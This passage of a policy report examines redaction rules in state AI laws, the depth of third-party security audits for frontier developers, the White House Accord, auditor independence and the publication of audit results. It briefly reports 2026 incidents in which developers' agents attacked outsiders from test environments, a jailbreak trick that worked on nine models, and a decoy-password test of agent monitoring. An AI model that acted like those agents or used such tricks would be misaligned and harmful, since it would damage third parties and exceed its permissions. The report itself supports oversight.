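The state laws all require publication but let companies make the first decision about what to redact. Companies may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Biden's revoked order required companies to report to the government but did not require publication, so it did not need a rule on public redactions.

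Embarrassment isn't on this list, but it can be hard to distinguish from the grounds that are. Suppose an auditor in Illinois finds that 11 contractors could have copied a model's weights in March, and that the company closed the gap in April. The company redacts this finding and cites cybersecurity. It might have a point if the finding reveals how the company arranges access in general. Or the gap might be permanently closed, in which case publishing the finding would help no attacker and would only show customers that the company had been careless. Someone reading the redacted report can't tell which is true.

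In the published version, the company has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The company can shorten an explanation that would itself reveal a secret, and it decides which explanations would. An accurate explanation can still tell the reader almost nothing. In the example, the company might write "details of access controls removed for security".

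State officials have some power over redactions. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, and Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a published document doesn't comply, or if the company makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that published an audit's praise and removed all its criticism might break the rule against misleading statements. But the attorney general would need some reason to suspect this before suing, and might have only the redacted copy. An employee could alert the attorney general, and Illinois protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general or the emergency management agency.

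Illinois's auditors can provide a better check on redactions, although the Act doesn't present it as one. They see the unredacted versions of what the company has published, and they audit compliance with a part of the Act that includes the redaction rules, so they can say whether the redactions to the framework and the transparency reports were necessary. They can't check the redactions to their own report, because the company makes those after the auditor has finished. The following year's auditor could, but by then the report would be a year old, and the company would have chosen that auditor too.

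The EU's arrangement is stronger because the AI Office has the full model report from the beginning, so its staff don't need a tip from a company employee to know that the public summary omits a finding. It is less certain that they will object, since the code gives companies so much room to decide that a summary is unnecessary.

A company knows better than a state official which details would help an attacker, so there is a case for letting it choose what to redact. A government office that collected every developer's unredacted audits would also be a tempting target for spies, but officials could read the full report without keeping a copy. Illinois already allows companies to make auditors work on the premises, and legislators could give a few state officials the same access on the same terms. They could also require the auditor to sign a statement that each redaction meets one of the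 legal grounds. This would take a few extra hours and would let readers know that someone outside the company had seen the redacted text.

Illinois would probably have to amend its Act to do either. New York's office could use its existing rule-making power to require a confidential list of redactions, with the reason for each.

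## Commissioning a third-party security audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo audits from 2028, and six leading AI companies have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Neither the law nor the promise specifies how thorough the audits must be. One company could pay for a week of attacks on its website and another for two years of access to its data centres, and both could announce they had passed an independent security audit.

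### What a company can already buy

Companies in every industry buy penetration tests, certification to the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2 reports. Accountants issue SOC 2 reports using criteria from the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants.

| Product | What the assessor does | What the company receives | Who else sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Tries to break into agreed systems | A list of flaws, with the steps to repeat each attack | Customers may get a short letter |
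| ISO 27001 certification | Checks that the company identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them and keeps both under review | A certificate valid for three years, subject to yearly checks | Anyone can see the certificate, but the detailed findings usually stay with the company |
| SOC 2 Type I | Judges whether the company's controls are suitably designed on a given date | A report with the accountant's opinion | Customers and partners, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
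| SOC 2 Type II | Also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months | A report with the opinion, the tests and any failures | Customers and partners, usually under a confidentiality agreement |

A customer learns much more from a Type II report than from a Type I report. Suppose a company's policy is to close employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the procedure could achieve this. For a Type II report, she might also check the accounts of 25 people who left in the past six months and find that two stayed open for nine days.

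The company decides which part of its business each audit covers. An ISO 27001 certificate for a customer support office can be valid without covering the servers that hold the model weights. The company also chooses most of its own controls, so two certified companies may protect similar systems very differently.

An AI developer still benefits from these assessments. A thief may need only a former contractor's password that still works, and any of the assessments could find it.

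### How strong an attacker the company can stop

None of these products specifies how capable the attackers are that the company must withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers, based on the attackers that a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
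|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

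A company could have a faultless SOC 2 Type II report and still be only at level 2. The accountant may have confirmed that engineers log in securely and that managers review access every quarter, but a foreign intelligence service could still bribe an engineer, tamper with a server before delivery, or exploit a software flaw nobody else knows about. A state may consider the weights of a leading model worth that effort, while few companies that buy SOC 2 reports own anything comparable.

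RAND's security levels rank groups of people trying to steal model weights, so they don't fit a company's own AI agents very well. An agent already has an account inside the network and can do serious damage without stealing anything. In the 2026 incidents, agents attacked outsiders from the test environments where developers and their contractors were running them. An accountant who samples employees' accounts could find no problems with them and never check what an agent's account can access. A developer therefore has to add its agents to the audit's scope explicitly.

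### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader examination designed for AI developers. In a frontier AI audit, an outside auditor rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

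Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part of it can be misleading. For example, an auditor might approve the public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. Engineers might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, such as a model that writes code and a tool that runs it. Or the company might defend its public interface well but leave the model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

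The auditor would examine the computing hardware and the company's decision-making as well as its models and software. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time, so records of chip use could reveal a model that the company hadn't mentioned.

Few companies could offer all this at once, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-2, auditors get "grey-box" access, a partial view of a model's internal workings. At AAL-3, they get "white-box" access, a full view.

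| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access and work | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests several versions of one system through its programming interface; reads some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Differences between the documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems |
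| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; repeats some of the company's tests; reads decision records; interviews staff in several departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and any major secret training run would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
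| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The findings hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The AAL describes how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is terrible. RAND's levels measure how strong the security is, so a useful opinion would include both levels. For example, an auditor might conclude at AAL-2 that the company could probably stop a criminal gang, which is what RAND's level 3 requires.

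Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an evaluation organisation, among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but regarded AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

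AAL-1 is a weak minimum for security in particular. The auditor concentrates on one system and accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them, so she could do everything AAL-1 requires without learning who can copy the weights. A developer worried about theft should start at AAL-2, even though it will probably cost at least $400,000 more.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues say. The AAL-4 figure looks low for an audit that requires several separate teams, constant monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain business if audits became normal. Their interest is a reason to check the estimates against the cost of early audits, but it doesn't weaken the argument for looking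 at the whole company.

### From the contract to the repairs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a criminal gang, perhaps with an employee's help, could copy the weights of its best model. It first needs a standard to be audited against. Its own security policy is the simplest choice, but a vague policy is easy to satisfy. RAND's recommended measures for level 3 are more demanding. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditors to use. The developer can partly fill this gap by writing testable statements into the contract, such as "no single employee can copy the weights" and "security staff will notice an attempt within 15 minutes".

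The audit should cover every place where the model's weights are stored, which may include the training cluster, the servers that handle customer requests, backups, a researcher's test machine and a data centre that a customer controls. If the contract covers only the first two, readers learn nothing about the other three from a favourable opinion. The auditor also needs the right to widen the scope, because she may find more copies during the audit.

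An audit team needs people who can break into networks, people who know how AI companies train and run models, and people trained to judge evidence. Few firms have all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole opinion. If nobody is responsible for the whole, the network specialist and the AI specialist may each assume that the other checked the agents' accounts.

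Next, the developer and auditor agree on access. In this example, the auditor needs logs, system settings, and interviews with engineers, but not a copy of the weights. She can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises or on a secured laptop, much as companies share secrets with a potential buyer before a merger. The company, in turn, shouldn't see the auditor's tests in advance.

The auditor should choose the samples of evidence herself. A list of authorised users that she watches an engineer extract from the live system is stronger evidence than the security department's own spreadsheet. If the two lists differ, the discrepancy is probably an important finding.

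The auditor also has to attack the controls, because reading rules and checking past cases won't show whether they would stop a thief. One safe method is to store a harmless file as large as the model's weights under the same protections. Testers with an ordinary engineer's account then try to get the file out of the company while the auditor times the response. To test the controls on agents, the auditor can leave a decoy password where an agent will find it and see whether the monitors react if the agent uses it. As in red-teaming, a failed attack is limited evidence that a control is strong.

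The auditor sends the company a draft of the facts before writing her conclusions. An engineer may show her a record that an account she thought was open had been disabled. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with their objections kept on file and unresolved disputes sent to arbitration. The danger is that the company will use this stage to negotiate a milder conclusion.

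Financial auditors have four kinds of opinion that would suit security audits. A clean opinion means the company met the standard. A qualified opinion means it met the standard except in a stated respect, such as its backups. An adverse opinion means it failed. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion and explains why. If the company refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference. They also want the board and senior executives to receive the full report. It should state the standard, the scope, any exclusions, the assurance level and the recommended fixes.

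The auditor should then return to test the repairs. The opinion should also specify when it lapses. For example, if the developer moves the weights to a new data centre in March, a favourable opinion from January no longer applies to them. Brundage and colleagues propose automatically flagging or downgrading a certification after such a change until an auditor has reviewed the change.

### The White House Accord

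On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review's summary, the companies committed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Accord is voluntary and contains no penalties.

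Trump's officials met the companies again on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for introducing the internal controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
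- Also by January 31, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The order of these dates is awkward, because a company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor will presumably test. Because even an AAL-1 audit takes several weeks, many board committees will probably hold their first review without an audit report. The board review is also the weakest promise. In the White House statement quoted by Reuters, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but will only "aim" to hold the review.

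Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they work as planned. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, which covers a company's own agents. But the Accord doesn't expressly mention the theft of weights, so a company could fulfil its promise without commissioning the kind of security audit described above.

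The Accord leaves most of the other terms open too. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't set auditors' qualifications, define independence, prescribe methods or reporting, or require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

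Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the Accord but argues that two developers could fulfil it with assessments of very different rigour. A developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or leave major risks out of the scope and let customers mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

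Schellman would gain from most of this, since accreditation requirements would favour already accredited firms over new competitors. But the National Law Review found the same gaps, and Brundage and colleagues had called for similar rules eight months before the Accord. Desai also warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers, a fair objection to applying AAL-2 to everyone.

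She gives one example of progress. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of agents. This makes SOC 2 more useful to companies that run agents, though the tests do little to show whether a foreign state could copy a model's weights.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditor

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist firm could hardly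 stay below that limit, so Brundage and colleagues accept that it may need to be higher for AI audits.

Non-profit evaluators can refuse developers' money, but they still need permission to see anything that isn't public, and they may lose that access if they publish harsh findings. Auditors therefore need a contract that guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever they find.

One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for an outside body to assign the auditors. A developer could reject one proposed auditor, with written reasons, in case the body picked a firm that lacked the right skills or had worked for a competitor. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require payment to come from a source other than the audited company, and they wanted progress on alternative ways of paying by the end of 2026. The Accord's signatories will be hiring their auditors by then,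 probably by choosing and paying them directly.

Control over an audit's scope can matter as much as the money. A company that expects an auditor to find problems with its backups can leave them out of the contract. Standard contract terms would make this harder, and the auditor could list every exclusion in the report and say who asked for it.

A firm that designed a company's access controls shouldn't audit them, because it would be judging its own work. California's AB 1405 will prohibit this from 2029 for the audits it covers. Individual auditors have similar conflicts if they used to work for the company or own its shares. A strict ban on such auditors would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked at the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which a recent employee who discloses any shares can do a narrow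 technical task for the audit but can't lead it.

Independence also depends on whether employees feel able to talk to the auditor. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will say less in interviews. An audit contract could name the topics that staff may discuss freely and bar the company from punishing them for it.

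Evaluators may also have commitments that make them look hostile to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These views aren't a financial conflict, and a worried auditor may search harder. But it is reasonable to ask evaluators to disclose their donors, for the same reason that commercial firms should disclose their clients.

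Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit. For ISO 27001, national accreditation bodies approve the organisations that issue certificates. SOC 2 auditors must be licensed accountants, and other accountants review their work. Frontier AI auditing has no established equivalent, and California is still setting up its register and its scheme for recognising verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a separate body, modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors, that could inspect audits and withdraw credentials. They want people from outside both the AI and auditing industries to have significant representation on the body's board, so that it doesn't serve the firms it oversees.

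### What makes security rules work

Good auditors achieve little if a company can ignore them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found four elements critical: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where any of these was weak, companies complied less widely and left more gaps in their security. The study also found that good schemes match their demands to each company's risk and resources, and consult the companies affected.

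By this test, the Accord has the beginnings of verification but little else. The companies will write their own minimum standards, and no agency can punish a company that misses a deadline.

Mitch and colleagues judge how four possible arrangements for AI would perform, though none of these schemes exists yet. They expect a mandatory government scheme to achieve the most security, including against hostile states, at the highest cost to industry. They expect self-regulation with voluntary help from government to achieve the least. The other two arrangements fall in between. In one, the government requires approval before federal agencies use a developer's models, and in the other, the industry runs its own certification scheme.

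Making approval for federal use depend on an audit looks like the most practical next step, because the White House could introduce this requirement through purchasing rules without waiting for Congress. Brundage and colleagues also recommend making audits a condition of government contracts. However, the requirement would not reach developers that don't sell to the government, and if it were too strict, some that do might stop.

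The industry's own scheme would demand less, but RAND's version of it would still go further than the Accord. Companies would undergo regular outside audits, and a public register would list those that passed. The organisation running the scheme could withdraw a company's certificate and announce publicly that the company had failed to comply.

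## Whether audit results should be published

RAND's proposed public register would show that a developer had passed its audit, but not which systems the auditor examined, how long the work took or what went wrong. Mitch and colleagues think companies would join the industry's scheme mainly because being left off the register would look bad, so even this fairly mild scheme depends on publishing something. People disagree about how much more the public should see, and who should see the rest.

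### Four answers

| Who sees the results | Who supports or allows it | What a member of the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Supporters of "full disclosure" in computer security; Illinois comes closest for AI | The report, though in Illinois the company can redact it |
| Authorities see the details, the public a summary | Brundage and colleagues; the EU's code is similar | The scope, the assurance level and the conclusions |
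| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | The accountants' body AICPA, for SOC 2 reports | Nothing, unless the company also buys a SOC 3 report |
| The company's board and executives | The White House Accord and California's AB 1405 both allow it | Whatever the company chooses to announce |

The strongest supporters of full disclosure are in computer security. Some people who find software flaws post the details on public mailing lists before a fix exists, sometimes with working attack code (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*). These people argue that posting the details forces the software's maker to hurry.

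Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The company could also publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, which would stop the company from publishing only the praise.

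The confidential SOC 2 report has a public counterpart, SOC 3, which uses the same criteria. A SOC 3 report contains the accountant's opinion, management's statement and a short description of the system, but not the detailed tests and results. If an accountant finds that two former employees' accounts stayed open too long, but doesn't think this serious enough to change her opinion, the finding will appear in the SOC 2 report but not in the SOC 3 report, whose readers will see only that the company passed.

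An AI developer could easily copy this pair of reports. A bank that buys the developer's model would get the details, but a company that isn't a customer would not, even if one of the developer's agents might break into its server. Hugging Face and the other victims of the 2026 incidents had an interest in how well developers contained their agents, whether or not they were the developers' customers.

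*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and non-profits. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked for their views on 50 possible safety practices. Of the 51 people who replied, 98% agreed that leading developers should have third parties audit their models. Most agreed that developers should publish the results of outside scrutiny, or summaries of them, unless this would reveal too much proprietary information or create a significant risk. The statement combined results with summaries, so the answers don't show which the experts preferred. GovAI chose whom to invite, so the respondents may not represent the field.

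### Checking a company's claims

Suppose a developer tells customers that no single employee can copy its model's weights. Customers have to take its word for this if the audit report is secret. Publishing the auditor's conclusion lets a journalist compare it with the advertising, and lets a customer ask why, for example, the auditor excluded backups. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

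Critics of publication reasonably fear that readers will take a clean opinion as proof that the product is safe. A hospital manager who reads that an outside firm has audited a chatbot may not notice that the auditor spent three weeks on one version, or know that an audit at the lowest assurance level (AAL-1) relies heavily on the company's own statements.

Keeping an audit report secret doesn't prevent people from mistaking a passed audit for a promise that the model is harmless. A company can withhold the report and still announce that it passed, and then nobody can point out how narrow the audit was. A published summary at least lets a better-informed reader correct the announcement. A narrowly worded conclusion also helps. In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues wrote for AAL-2, the auditor says only that she reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it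 followed its release procedure for one deployment. Few people would read that as a promise that the model is harmless.

### Comparing companies

The best-known evidence that publishing inspection results changes behaviour comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to have restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

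Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 to study hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, which helped the researchers separate their effect from other changes. They estimated that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

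A later study undermined the finding that the grades reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness there was already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties without grades, they found the same apparent effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

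This also weakens the claim that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more generous, and they used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really had improved. Without that evidence, higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more generous inspectors or both. The same doubt applies to a figure from the Transparency Policy Project, that the share of the county's restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003. The study is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple, comparable result, but much weaker evidence that their response makes anyone safer.

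AI audits also lack most of the features that made restaurant grades comparable. County inspectors visited every restaurant, mostly at random, and applied the same scoring system. Frontier developers will mostly choose their own auditors, and there is no generally accepted standard yet. If one developer's audit covers every copy of its weights and another's covers only the training cluster, a buyer who compares the two auditors' opinions may choose the less secure company.

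Publishing audit results could make the audits less rigorous. If a bad report reduces sales, a developer has a reason to leave its weakest systems out of the audit or hire a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues call the search for a lenient firm "opinion shopping". A developer that expects only its directors to read the report can invite a harsher examination with less risk to sales.

Publishing the exclusions and the auditor's name makes these tactics easier to see, and a legal minimum scope would make them harder to use. Sharing the report confidentially with customers creates a similar temptation. A developer can also have a specialist search freely for weaknesses and report only to the board, and separately undergo a public audit with a fixed scope. The public audit would be poorly suited to finding unexpected weaknesses, but it would let buyers compare companies on the same terms.

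Leaving publication to the market may work less well for AI audits than for restaurant hygiene cards. In theory, the safest company publishes first, the next safest publishes to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Jin and Leslie found that voluntary display of the hygiene cards worked almost as well as compulsory display, although restaurants may have expected it to become compulsory soon. The theory assumes that customers treat silence as a bad sign, but an AI developer can say that it is protecting its security. Because this is sometimes true, customers can infer less from its silence than from a restaurant's failure to display its card.

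### Faster repairs

Publication can also make a company fix flaws sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from two organisations that collected reports of software flaws. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance that its maker would release a fix at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high.

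The comparison applies well to many security findings. If an auditor discovers that a former contractor can still log in, an engineer can close the account that afternoon, and the prospect of press coverage would encourage her manager to make sure she does. But it applies poorly to a model that helps with dangerous requests, because public pressure might produce a hasty filter that blocks little beyond the example in the report.

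### Helping attackers

The usual objection to publication is that attackers will use the report to find weaknesses. In a 2006 study, Arora and colleagues tested what happens when software flaws become public. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users that researchers connect to the internet to record attacks. The study covered 328 flaws over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

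On average, flaws that were public and had a fix attracted more attacks than those that were secret or had no fix. But once the researchers allowed for the passage of time, they found that releasing a fix for an already public flaw reduced attacks. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, probably because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was and many owners are slow to install it.

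These results are old, and honeypots can't show how a spy agency would attack a chosen company. The study also covered few secret flaws, only 38 in the first period and five in the last. Its sample came from a public database, so it could not include flaws that never became public. Even so, the study undermines the view that every disclosure leads to more attacks.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of security flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets, but the total volume of attacks stayed the same. Earlier attacks are still harmful if defenders need time to prepare. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws at once, possibly because security staff were overstretched. If several developers published their audits in the same week, their security teams and customers might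 face the same difficulty.

A formula from Arora and colleagues helps show what is different about AI. Suppose a share n of all machines have a flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those flawed machines have installed the fix. Someone who launches k attacks at random can then expect kn(1 − θ) successes. With 1,000 attacks, half of all machines affected and the fix installed on 80% of those, that is 100 successes. Publication tends to increase the number of attackers who know about the flaw, while a fix increases θ.

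For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can apply a fix for every customer at once. If the fix works, θ goes from 0 to nearly 1 in a day, which makers of ordinary software can rarely achieve. This favours publishing after the fix. But for stolen or downloadable weights, θ may stay near 0 permanently, because anyone with a copy can ignore the fix. A jailbreak may also work on other developers' models. In the Gray Swan competition, the fake-simulation trick worked on nine models, so one developer's report on such a trick could endanger several other developers' customers.

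### When secrecy protects anyone

The law professor Peter Swire gave a more general account in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Many programmers believe that openness improves security, while soldiers believe the opposite, and Swire argued that each group is right about its own circumstances. The effect depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. The names below are Swire's, and the examples apply his model to AI audits.

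| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the dates of the audit | Open source: a finding that managers skipped three access reviews |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of the alarms around the weights | Information sharing: a jailbreak that works on several companies' models |

There is no security reason to hide anything in the top row. The alarm positions should stay secret. The jailbreak is a harder case because other developers need to know about it, but attackers could use it too. Swire's solution is to share such information only with selected defenders.

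Swire also asks how long a secret is likely to last. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first attacker, but it won't catch the second if the first escapes and talks. Secrecy is more useful when attackers get few tries, learn little from each one and don't share what they learn, and when defenders can alter the hidden defense between attacks. By this test, secrecy does little to protect a public chatbot, because thousands of people can try to break it from home and they share what works. It is more useful for a company's internal network, where each attempt to get in risks setting off an alarm.

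In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued for greater caution with AI and warned researchers against simply adopting the disclosure habits of computer security. They asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others prevent misuse. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a remedy and spread it widely. Software flaws are usually easy to remedy because the maker can write a fix and send it to everyone. Many AI harms, however, exploit people or institutions. If a paper explains how to generate convincing fraudulent letters, nobody can send an update to everyone who might receive one.

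Their argument is persuasive for working jailbreaks and for anything that would help someone make a weapon, but less so for most of a security audit. They were writing about research papers. A paper on a new technique is useful to anyone with a computer, while a finding about a contractor's login is useful only against one company, and only until someone closes the account. An auditor's conclusion that the company couldn't stop a criminal gang falls in between. It contains no instructions, but it might attract the gang, so the company needs time to improve its security before the public hears about it.

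### Publishing only what a company fails to fix

The US regulator of financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives audit firms time to fix some weaknesses before it makes them public. It inspects the firms and publishes a report on each. The part of the report about individual audits that the firm did badly is public from the start. By law, the PCAOB must at first withhold the part about weaknesses in how the firm controls the quality of its work. If the firm deals with a criticism in that part to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, the PCAOB never publishes it.

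The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how this works. The firm submits evidence of its repairs. Inspectors consider whether the firm has actually changed something, and whether the change addresses the criticism, is suitably designed, has been put into practice, and works. The board then decides whether the repairs are adequate. If it decides they are not, the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision. The PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns the decision.

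The rule gives a firm a reason to repair weaknesses quickly without disclosing them while they are still open. But the board can accept suitable steps and reasonable progress instead of a finished repair, which makes sense for a long project but also lets the board be lenient. The threat of publication also fails sometimes. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* reports that the board exposed weaknesses at two of the largest firms year after year. Because the rule covers every inspected firm, there is no comparison group to show how much faster it makes them act.

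For AI, 12 months is too long because a company could release several major models before the deadline. Closing an unused account should take days, while replacing insecure hardware might take most of a year, so the auditor would have to set a deadline for each repair. Someone other than the company would also have to judge the result. Illinois officials can't easily do this because the law entitles them only to the redacted report. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it receives the full model reports, although those are not security audits.

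Another drawback of the rule is that customers never learn about weaknesses the firm has repaired. But publishing every repaired finding would remove the rule's reward for repairing them. The firm could instead publish the number of serious findings, how many it had fixed and how long the slowest repair took. Readers would then learn whether the firm was careful without learning how to break in.

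### Exposing lenient auditors

If audit opinions are public, people can notice when one firm approves every client, or when thieves rob a company a month after its auditor praised its security. This should make auditors more careful about their reputations. But there are so few frontier developers that such patterns would take years to appear, and a firm that approved all four of its clients might have had four good clients. Readers can learn little from a published opinion about how thoroughly the auditor checked.

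In financial auditing, the PCAOB addresses this by re-examining a selection of each firm's audits. In its 2022 and 2023 inspections, it found that the four largest firms had not collected enough evidence to support their opinions in 26% of the audits it examined, which readers could not have learned from the opinions alone.

Even the inspectors' results may be unreliable. The rate fell to 20% in the 2024 inspections and 8% in the 2025 ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, a drop far too large to be chance. The firms may have improved, but the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation.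 Outsiders can't check it because the draft reports and the firms' objections are confidential.

His suspicion may be wrong, but AI audits would have the same problem. If the public sees only the final version of an audit, it can't tell whether the auditor dropped a finding because it was mistaken or because she wanted to keep the client. The auditor could publish how many findings she removed or softened after the company commented, and let an oversight body see the reasons. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

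### Candour and lawsuits

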